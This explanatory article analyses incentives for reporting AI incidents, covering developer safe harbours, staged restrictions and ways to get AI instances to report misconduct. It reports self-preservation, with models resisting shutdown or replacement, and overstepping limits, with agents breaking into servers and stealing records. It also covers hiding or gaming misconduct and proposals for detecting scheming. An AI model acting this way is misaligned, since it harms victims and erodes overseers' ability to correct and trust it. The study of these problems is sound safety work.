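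An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Cybersecurity companies already share information about threats, but often about attacks by outsiders. A developer reporting to SAFE might have to describe an attack by its own model. A supplier of chips or security software probably has less to lose from such a report than the developer does.

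Even NASA's involvement doesn't guarantee that companies will join. The agency also administers a similar programme for American railways, but only 23 of 800 companies had joined by 2022, according to Wei and Heim. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be reluctant too, since they compete fiercely and have been unwilling to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other reporting programmes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

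Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, pointed out that controllers and radar operators can see what aircraft are doing without a report, but an AI overseer often depends on what developers tell it. A safe harbour can't replace outside detection, because a waiver is worth little to a developer that doesn't expect to be caught. In the example, a developer that reports still pays $40 million in compensation, so staying silent has a lower expected cost once the chance of discovery falls below 8%.

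### Victims and secrecy

The SAFE draft, as quoted by TinyFish, states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish warns that lawyers could demand the logs a member preserves for the exchange. That risk gives companies a reason to keep fewer records, and Wei and Heim say some firms already do this when they fear lawsuits. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court, though the physicians might not act as they said.

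Protecting everything would be unfair to victims, because a hospital whose records an AI agent had stolen might be unable to prove its case. A legislature could protect only the confidential report and the analysis based on it. Courts could still obtain the original logs, and the developer would have to tell victims what happened. Victims would then be at least as well off as if nobody had written a report, and much better off than if the developer had kept quiet. The example therefore leaves the $40 million in compensation in place, and reporting can still cost the developer less than keeping quiet.

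Confidential reporting may also keep embarrassing failures from the public. Accascina proposes keeping the reports confidential but making the lessons public, with narrow, temporary exceptions that someone other than the company can review. NASA takes much the same approach and opens its database and safety bulletins to everyone. If SAFE shared its lessons only with members, other developers could repeat mistakes members already understood.

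Publishing lessons about AI can be harder, because describing a fault may help attackers exploit it. Delaying publication briefly so that the developer can repair the fault would reduce this risk. Customers may still want to know which model failed, so a safe harbour may have to require the developer to name it if customers need to protect themselves.

### What California protects

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, also recommends safe harbours, but in its key principles it proposes them for outside evaluators, not for developers that disclose their own incidents. An outside researcher who found a way round a model's safeguards might benefit. The report separately supports a system for reporting harms after a model's release, partly so that existing regulators can see where they need to act.

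California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates a framework for independent assessment. Senator Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. By the start of 2028, a state agency must set out how auditors can apply for official designation as independent verification organisations. The agency must consider the auditors' expertise and independence. An auditor may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

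The law gives audited developers only modest help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law doesn't make a developer liable solely for failing to meet such a standard, and it doesn't require audits. It also doesn't waive a penalty or limit a withdrawal for a developer that reports an incident.

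An audit could reduce a developer's losses without making it more willing to report. If an audit helped the developer in the example cut its compensation from $40 million to $20 million, reporting would cost $480 million instead of $500 million, and silence would cost $96 million instead of $100 million. Better auditing might still prevent some incidents or raise the chance of discovery.

### A narrow restriction before withdrawal

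Aviation and environmental regulators can reduce or waive an offender's punishment and still remove the danger. NASA passes reports of urgent hazards to the FAA without names, so the FAA can have a damaged runway repaired while the pilot who reported the damage keeps flying. The EPA waives part of a company's fine but still makes the company stop polluting. For an AI developer, removing the danger may mean withdrawing the model, which is most of what the developer stands to lose.

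A regulator could encourage self-reporting by promising to respond first with a narrow restriction. If an agent broke into a server, for example, the regulator might first block the model's internet access during agent tasks but let customers keep using it as a chatbot. If tests showed that this wasn't enough, the regulator could limit the model to a few closely monitored customers. It would order a full withdrawal only if that also failed or if the developer missed a deadline for repairs.

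Some evidence suggests that narrow restrictions can work. OpenAI found that a model could be far less prone to break into systems in the public ChatGPT setting, and Anthropic says its new classifier blocks nearly all uses of the technique that led to Fable 5's shutdown. A staged approach might therefore have kept Fable 5 available with extra filtering. However, both results come from the developers, and even a small failure rate can lead to many incidents if millions of people use a model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request a restriction instead of a withdrawal, but doesn't require the Commission to try a restriction first.

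Suppose the initial restriction costs the developer $20 million in sales, the regulator waives the fine, and the developer still pays victims $40 million. The developer then loses $60 million for certain, and another $400 million if the regulator later withdraws the model. Its expected loss depends on how likely it thinks withdrawal is.

| Chance of withdrawal after a self-report | Expected cost of reporting |
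|---|---|
| 0% | $60 million |
| 5% | $80 million |
| 10% | $100 million |
| 25% | $160 million |

Staying silent still costs the developer $100 million, so it has a reason to report only if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is below 10%. For a near miss with no victims to compensate, the threshold is 18%.

This leniency weakens deterrence somewhat. If the chance of withdrawal is 5%, an incident costs the developer $80 million on average instead of $100 million, so it has less reason to prevent one. The regulator could make up almost all of the difference by keeping $19 million of the fine. This follows Kaplow and Shavell's principle that a violator who reports should pay about as much as it would expect to lose by staying silent.

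A developer might also file a vague report to secure the protection. OpenAI's email to Australia, for example, called the Medicare breach a "security vulnerability". To discourage this, the regulator could limit the protection to conduct the developer clearly disclosed. If the report mentioned a software flaw but left out that an agent had exploited it, the developer would face the usual penalties for the agent's conduct. The developer could still send a short notice first and add details later, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents.

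Excluding deliberate violations would be harder for AI than in aviation. Rotor & Wing International notes that even for pilots, determining whether an act was "inadvertent and not deliberate" can be daunting. An AI instance may plan an intrusion in detail even though nobody at the developer wanted one. A workable rule would probably depend on what the developer's staff knew and did. It might exclude a company that restarted a test after learning that its agents were breaking out, but include one that had no warning.

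### When the fault is dangerous

The promise of safe harbour is hardest to keep when a developer reports a dangerous fault. The regulator already has the information, and leaving the model on sale could put people at risk. If someone then died in a similar incident, few people would accept the promise as an excuse for not withdrawing the model.

The case for the promise depends on the faults the regulator would otherwise never hear about. Suppose 100 developers each discover a fault that will cause another $10 million of harm if nobody acts. If they all expect a withdrawal and keep quiet, the regulator learns of only 20 faults, and the other 80 cause $800 million of harm. If a staged response leads them all to report, and the initial restriction prevents 90% of the harm, the faults cause $100 million of harm in total. The staged response would result in less harm overall as long as the restriction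 prevented more than 20% of the harm from the reported faults.

Some developers would report anyway, as several did in 2026. If half did, the restriction would have to prevent more than 60% of the harm. A regulator that has just received a report will probably focus on that fault rather than the other 99. Withdrawing the model would reduce the remaining harm from $1 million to nothing, and the regulator wouldn't see the reports it lost as a result. But if other developers raised their estimate of the chance of withdrawal from 5% to 25%, their expected cost of reporting would rise from $80 million to $160 million, which would give them a reason not to report.

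A promise in law is harder to break than one in an agency's guidance. The FAA's waiver is set out in a circular that, by its own terms, has no legal force, and the agency nearly abolished it in 1979, after three years. A law could require the regulator to explain in writing why it had skipped a stage, or to get an independent panel's approval. But a regulator can't bind other governments. If three governments could each withdraw a model, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would withdraw it would be 14%. Reporting would then cost $117 million, which is more than staying silent would cost.

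A regulator could also exclude the most dangerous faults from the promise, as the EPA excludes serious harm. This would be more honest than making a promise it couldn't keep, but it would remove the incentive to report the faults that matter most. The regulator could still promise to test repairs for these faults promptly and keep the withdrawal as short as possible. If six months off the market costs $400 million, 19 days (the length of Fable 5's shutdown) would cost about $42 million. Adding compensation would bring the developer's loss from reporting to $82 million, which is still less than it would lose by staying silent.

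If a dangerous fault takes six months to repair, a short withdrawal isn't possible. Waiving the fine would still leave the developer with a loss of $440 million, and would lower the surcharge needed to discourage concealment only from $2 billion to $1.7 billion. Without a surcharge, the developer would have a financial reason to report only if the chance of discovery were above 88%.

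## Protection and rewards for AI instances that report

A safe harbour changes what a developer stands to lose, but it doesn't protect or reward the instance that saw the misconduct. An instance might keep quiet because a report could get its model shut down, because it has no way to reach a human, or because training rewarded it for hiding mistakes. Researchers and developers have suggested measures against each of these problems and tried some of them, mostly to get a model to report on itself rather than on another instance.

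| Measure | What it would change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise only the agents responsible | Most witnesses would no longer share the penalty | Proposal |
| Give instances a channel to humans | A report would have somewhere to go | Tested for a model's objections to its own task |
| Reward confessions separately in training | Hiding misconduct would no longer earn more than admitting it | Tested by OpenAI |
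| Keep the weights of retired models | Withdrawal would not mean deletion | Adopted by Anthropic |
| Pay for reports | Reporting would bring a gain | Tested on a small scale |
| Offer amnesty to escaped models | Coming forward would be safer than hiding | Proposal |
| Threaten deletion unless a model confesses | Silence would no longer protect it | Proposal |

### Telling one agent from another

If only the offending instance were penalized, an innocent witness would lose nothing by reporting it. The law would first need a way to identify which AI agent did what. *How to Count AIs* divides this into the problems of "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to a human who can be held responsible for it. Thick identity distinguishes AI agents from one another, so that a penalty reaches the one whose goals led to the harm.

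The article explains thick identity with a story about twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, this doesn't restrain Betty, and the law should punish whichever twin is guilty. But if both are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything Betty does so that Betty can carry on, and only punishing both will deter them. The right scope for a penalty therefore depends on whether the agents share goals, and instances with the same weights may or may not share them. In the article's example, one instance of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, and it is difficult to say whether they would cooperate or compete.

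The proposed remedy is a company that humans own and AIs run, called an "A-corp". The AI in charge holds a digital key and gives other instances limited tokens, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100. Each action carries a signature that an investigator can trace through the tokens to the company and its owner. The company uses its own property to pay for any harm, so nobody has to work out what each instance wants.

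This narrows the penalty to the instances in one A-corp. An A-corp can't defend itself by saying that only one of its AIs was at fault. If it has $1 million and owes $200,000 because one of its 18 instances broke into a server, all 18 have a fifth less to work with, so a member that reports the break-in reduces its own resources. If 100,000 instances of the same model are in use, the 99,982 outside that A-corp could report the break-in without sharing the penalty, although few of them could have seen it.

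Legal identity can narrow a punishment, but its benefit is limited because the instances share weights. As a precaution, a regulator will want to restrict every instance that may have the same fault, no matter who pays the damages. The signatures might still help indirectly if they showed that the misconduct happened only under one company's instructions, because a regulator would then have better grounds for restricting that use instead of the whole model.

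### A channel and an instruction to use it

Agents sometimes stay silent for reasons that have little to do with penalties. The few agents that considered alerting a human during the Hugging Face attack thought it wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. A developer could give each instance a tool for messaging a human team and state in its instructions that reporting a breach is part of its job. Reports need to reach someone outside the group of agents, because agents may otherwise warn only each other. Reports might also need to go outside the company if the developer has its own reasons to ignore them.

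Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a similar test by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. They gave Claude 3 Opus tasks it was inclined to object to and tested whether letting it object openly would stop it from lying to them. In one version, it could take its objection to Fish. In another, objecting came with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took that deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the $4,000. But offering the donation changed its behaviour no more than letting it take its objection to Fish.

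For this model, a channel alone worked about as well as a channel with a payment attached. This is only one model, and objecting to its own task differs from reporting another instance. Still, a developer would be wise to try a channel without payment first, since it is cheaper and doesn't give instances a reason to invent misconduct.

A reporting channel can also produce too many reports. Suppose a developer has a million runs a day, 100 of which contain a breach. If instances report 90% of the breaches and wrongly report 0.1% of the other runs, the human team receives 90 true reports and about 1,000 false ones each day. Another AI system could sort them, but if it uses the same weights, it may make the same mistakes.

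### Confessions without a penalty

Training can give a model a reason to hide misconduct. If a model earns a reward for an answer that looks correct, it may lose that reward by admitting that it cheated. OpenAI has tried to remove this conflict with "confessions", in which the model reports, after its main answer, whether it broke any rules or cut corners. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest*, training rewards the confession only for honesty, and what the model confesses doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

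Barak, Wu and colleagues, who worked on the method, compare it to an anonymous tip line where a model that turns itself in collects a reward and also keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving. Suppose cheating on a task earns one point, an honest failure earns none, and an honest confession adds one point. A model that cheats then gets two points if it confesses and one if it hides the cheating. If the developer took back the point for cheating whenever the model confessed, the model would get one point either way and have no reason to prefer honesty.

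The method doesn't discourage cheating. In the example, a model that fails honestly and says so gets only one point, fewer than a model that cheats and confesses. The developer has to prevent cheating in some other way, perhaps by using the confessions to find and repair tasks that are easy to cheat on.

OpenAI reports that models admitted misconduct in their confessions even when they had hidden it in their main answers. Confessions also worked when the model gave its main answer without first writing out any reasoning. When a confession failed, the usual cause was confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed, rather than an attempt to mislead. *Split Personality Training* (2026), a paper on a rival method, describes the rate of missed misconduct as low. The results are still early, and eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*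 (2025) notes that OpenAI presented the work as a proof of concept. Confusion is also a serious limitation, because models tend to be lenient toward actions they have just taken, and an instance that sees nothing wrong with an intrusion won't confess to it.

*Split Personality Training* points out that training a model to confess changes the same weights it uses for its ordinary work, which could in theory make it worse at that work. The paper's method instead trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the developer switches on only for the report, so the training can't change how the model behaves when the adapter is off. The paper also describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more willing to admit hidden objectives, so candour about small matters may carry over to larger ones.

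This approach doesn't require the instance to believe a promise. If training has made it likely to confess, it may do so whether or not it expects leniency. But OpenAI's rule that confessions aren't held against the model applies only to rewards in training, so a confession made in real use could still lead the developer to withdraw the model.

Repeated withdrawals could even undo the training. If ten versions of a model misbehave equally often but confess to 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their misconduct, they confess to 55% on average. If the developer keeps the three versions with the fewest confessions because they look safest, the average falls to 20%, although no version lost a reward for confessing. A developer that uses confessions to choose between versions would need an independent measure of how often each one misbehaves.

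Confessions cover a model's own conduct. A developer could extend the method to peer reports by showing an instance the record of another instance's work and rewarding it only for an accurate account. The report would have to leave the other instance's reward unchanged, because otherwise the reporting instance might again be reluctant to harm a colleague.

### Keeping the weights

A developer can also make withdrawal less final. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company hopes this will help reduce four drawbacks of retiring models. Some Claude models have taken harmful steps in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value a particular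 model, and researchers still have things to learn from old ones. Most speculatively, models might have morally relevant preferences about their retirement.

The first of these bears most directly on reporting. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own continued existence, and although it strongly preferred ethical means, it resorted to worse ones when it had no alternative. If a model may misbehave to avoid being replaced, it might also withhold a report that it expects to lead to its deletion. Suppose, as before, that a report would raise the chance of withdrawal from 2% to 10%, and that an instance behaves as if deletion would be a loss of 100 and storage a loss of 30. Reporting then adds an expected loss of 8 if the developer deletes withdrawn models, and 2.4 if it stores them.

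The promise works only if the model's behaviour tends to protect its weights. *How to Count AIs* makes this objection and adds that stored weights can do nothing until somebody runs them. An instance trying to finish its own task gains little from a copy on a disk. But the article also cites a test by Palisade in which researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. The existence of other copies therefore seems to affect the behaviour of at least those models.

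Anthropic has gone somewhat further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In an interview before its retirement, the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and the company gave it a weekly newsletter for at least three months. Anthropic doesn't promise to do the same for other models or to act on everything they ask for, largely because costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it keeps running. Storing models is much cheaper. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi praised the original promise as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but said much remained to be done.

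The promise makes no exception for a model that Anthropic withdraws after an incident. OpenAI encrypted the weights of its Hugging Face prototype, so it too has evidently stored a misbehaving model instead of deleting it, but it has not publicly promised to keep it. A regulator can usually stop a model from doing harm without destroying it, so preservation is one of the easier concessions to offer, although storing a dangerous model carries a risk of theft.

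### Payment and amnesty

Payment could make up for any remaining loss. The case for payment is strongest with a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, that isn't yet capable enough to pursue them successfully. Such a model may have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting influence, and a more capable successor with different goals will probably replace it soon. A modest but reliable reward for admitting its misalignment, or for reporting another model's, could then be worth more to it than waiting. Some supporters of such deals would put the reward in a foundation that acts for the model and releases most of the money only once humans can check that the model kept its side of the deal.

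The reward must be greater than the model's loss from reporting divided by the instance's estimate of the probability that the developer will keep its promise. In the example, an instance that puts this probability at 50% would need a reward worth more than 16 if the developer deletes withdrawn models, but only more than 4.8 if it stores them. A more believable promise also reduces the reward needed.

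In May 2025, two researchers tested this idea in a small tournament. They asked several models, five times each, to report their own misalignment in exchange for a share of $100. Better evidence earned a larger share, and the models could say how to spend the money. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported itself all five times and Gemini 2.0 Flash once. The other models generally said they weren't misaligned. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that the offer gave it a reason to make something up.

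The reports revealed little. The Gemini models said they could make things up or produce biased content and propaganda, all of which people already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro also suggested that its interest in the reward was itself a subtle form of scheming. The organisers accepted all six reports and split the money equally, at about $17 each. They donated Gemini 2.5 Pro's share to alignment research, as it had asked. Gemini 2.0 Flash had asked for tests of its own biases, so they ran one. It chose the stereotyped answer 68% of the time, where 50% would indicate no bias.

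The money may not have caused the reports. In trial runs, the organisers told the models that it was a test and they would receive nothing, and the behaviour looked similar. This agrees with the result for Claude 3 Opus, where offering a donation had no effect beyond that of offering a chance to object. Neither experiment rules out that payment could work, since the sums were small and nobody knows whether the models had anything serious to hide. But a developer that sees more reports after offering money shouldn't assume the money caused them.

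A deal might be bad for the model even if the developer honours it. Peter Salib, a law professor who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, told Transformer that a model which admits misalignment gives its developer a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. If the model's goals depend on working in the world, money may not make up for losing the chance to do so.

An amnesty would offer freedom from punishment instead of money. One proposal would let an AI that has escaped human control continue to exist if it came forward, obeyed the law and cooperated with people. Supporters argue that such an AI would probably be weaker than the leading companies' models and that it is better to know about it early. A critic asked whether the AI could lobby politicians, run for office or exploit legal loopholes, and was told that legislatures would settle the limits over time. To qualify, the AI would have to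 possess its own code and be able to maintain itself, so an instance running on its developer's computers would not be eligible, even if it had reported a serious crime.

### A threat of deletion

Guive, in *Testing for Scheming with Model Deletion*, proposes nearly the reverse of preserving weights. A developer would train a model in a secure data centre and tell it that its weights will soon be deleted. The threat has to be real. The model could avoid deletion only by escaping, or by admitting that it had been scheming and agreeing to let researchers study it in return for a later reward. (Scheming here means deliberately manipulating its own training in order to gain power later for goals its developers didn't intend.)

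A schemer is hard to expose with ordinary tests because it can behave well and wait. A threat of deletion would remove the option of waiting, just as silence no longer protects a surgical team that will be punished unless someone names the culprit. Guive would count an attempt to escape or bargain as evidence of scheming, and acceptance of deletion as evidence against it.

The strength of the evidence depends on how differently schemers and other models would respond. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being a schemer, and that 60% of schemers would resist deletion but only 5% of other models would. Resistance then raises the probability of scheming to 75%, and acceptance lowers it to about 10%. If only 20% of schemers would resist, resistance raises the probability to 50% and acceptance lowers it to about 17%, so acceptance is very weak evidence against scheming.

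Guive discusses several reasons why schemers might not resist deletion. A model might not believe the threat, so the developer could sign a contract to pay a third party, say, $10 billion if the developer didn't carry it out. A model might also accept deletion to make its type look safe, so that developers would train similar models with similar goals. That would require the model to care more about the goals being achieved than about achieving them itself, and to expect later models to share them. Resistance doesn't prove that a model is a schemer, since a harmless model might try to escape in imitation of a fictional AI.

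Critics reply that a model with little chance of escape gains little by resisting, even if it is scheming. They think the reward provides most of the incentive to confess, and a developer can offer it without a threat. Guive argues that a schemer can refuse an ordinary offer and bide its time, so a developer learns more from a refusal when the alternative is deletion. Other critics dislike the threat itself, partly because the model may deserve moral consideration and partly because they fear a future in which people and powerful AIs routinely threaten one another.

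The test also gives an innocent model a reason to confess falsely. If honesty leads to deletion and a false confession leads to study and a reward, any model that tends to protect its own existence may claim to be a schemer. The developer would have to demand evidence that an innocent model couldn't produce, but a real schemer might not be able to produce it either.

### Whether a model would believe the promise

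Any offer of protection depends on the model's trust, which is hard to establish when the developer controls what the model sees and remembers. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that developers routinely test models with invented situations. A model offered payment for evidence against itself could reasonably treat the offer as another test. Once it has answered, the developer has the evidence, while the instance may end and remember nothing of the deal.

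Redwood Research suggests three remedies. Developers could refuse to deceive models about deals or situations that closely resemble them. They could also choose a phrase, an "honesty string", and never lie to a model when it is present. They would filter the phrase out of messages from outsiders so that nobody else could use it to gain the model's trust. Lastly, they could promise to compensate models that suffered by helping, including those that had acted on false information, and keep the weights and other records needed to work out later what they owed.

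Each remedy restricts research to some degree. For example, an experiment that threatens instances with an invented penalty could make later models less likely to believe a real promise of protection. The honesty string avoids this as long as researchers leave it out of such experiments. But it works only if models have learned what it means, and a model can't independently check that its developer has always followed this rule.

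A promise may also fail to reach the instance that needs it. Transformer notes that a deal with one instance may not bind any of the others. Redwood Research proposes that developers tell other instances that a copy has accepted a deal and ask them to honour it because they share the copy's goals. The Istanbul and Copenhagen example shows why they might not. A reward for reporting is simpler if the developer offers it to every instance on the same terms, because no instance then has to rely on another's agreement.

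Later models can also learn from how developers treated earlier ones. News about OpenAI's locked-away prototype will probably enter the training data of many future models. A model could conclude from it that misconduct has consequences, or that getting caught does. The case can't show that an instance fares better if it reports, because none of the agents in the attack alerted a human. It isn't known whether models draw such lessons, but the possibility is worth taking seriously because Transformer reports that Anthropic partly blames its models' misconduct on dystopian science fiction in their training data.

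Developers could build a better record by keeping their promises publicly. The organisers of the tournament planned to record payments where anyone could check them, and Anthropic has published what it did for Opus 3, but those promises cost little to keep. A developer would set a stronger precedent if it learned of a serious fault from an instance's report and then, at real expense, restricted the model narrowly and kept its weights. Even so, the developer also chooses the next model's training data, so that model has no independent way to tell whether the record is complete.

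### Reports made for the reward

If reports are rewarded, some will be false. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of verifiable evidence of past scheming. This could give a model a reason to scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. Even if the developer's checks caught 90% of fabricated reports, a fabricated report would still earn $500 on average, and a thousand would earn $500,000.

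Rewarding only reports of misconduct that began before the offer would stop models from staging new incidents, but it wouldn't work for a permanent programme. If instances are rewarded for reporting each other, one could also commit a minor breach so that another could report it. Instances with the same weights might do this without discussing it, since each could predict what the other would do.

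The confessions method avoids part of this problem by rewarding accuracy rather than admissions of guilt. A developer could likewise reward an instance for correctly reporting whether it had seen a breach, including when it had seen none. But if only 1% of runs contain a breach, an instance that always says no will be right 99% of the time. The developer could plant breaches in half of the runs it checks, so that always saying no would be right only half the time.

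Planting breaches deceives the instances, which an honest developer is trying to avoid. Redwood Research thinks a developer can get most of the benefit by telling models that some of what they see is false, without saying which parts. An instance might then ignore a real breach because it assumes someone planted it. It would therefore need instructions to report both real and planted breaches, and the same reward for each.
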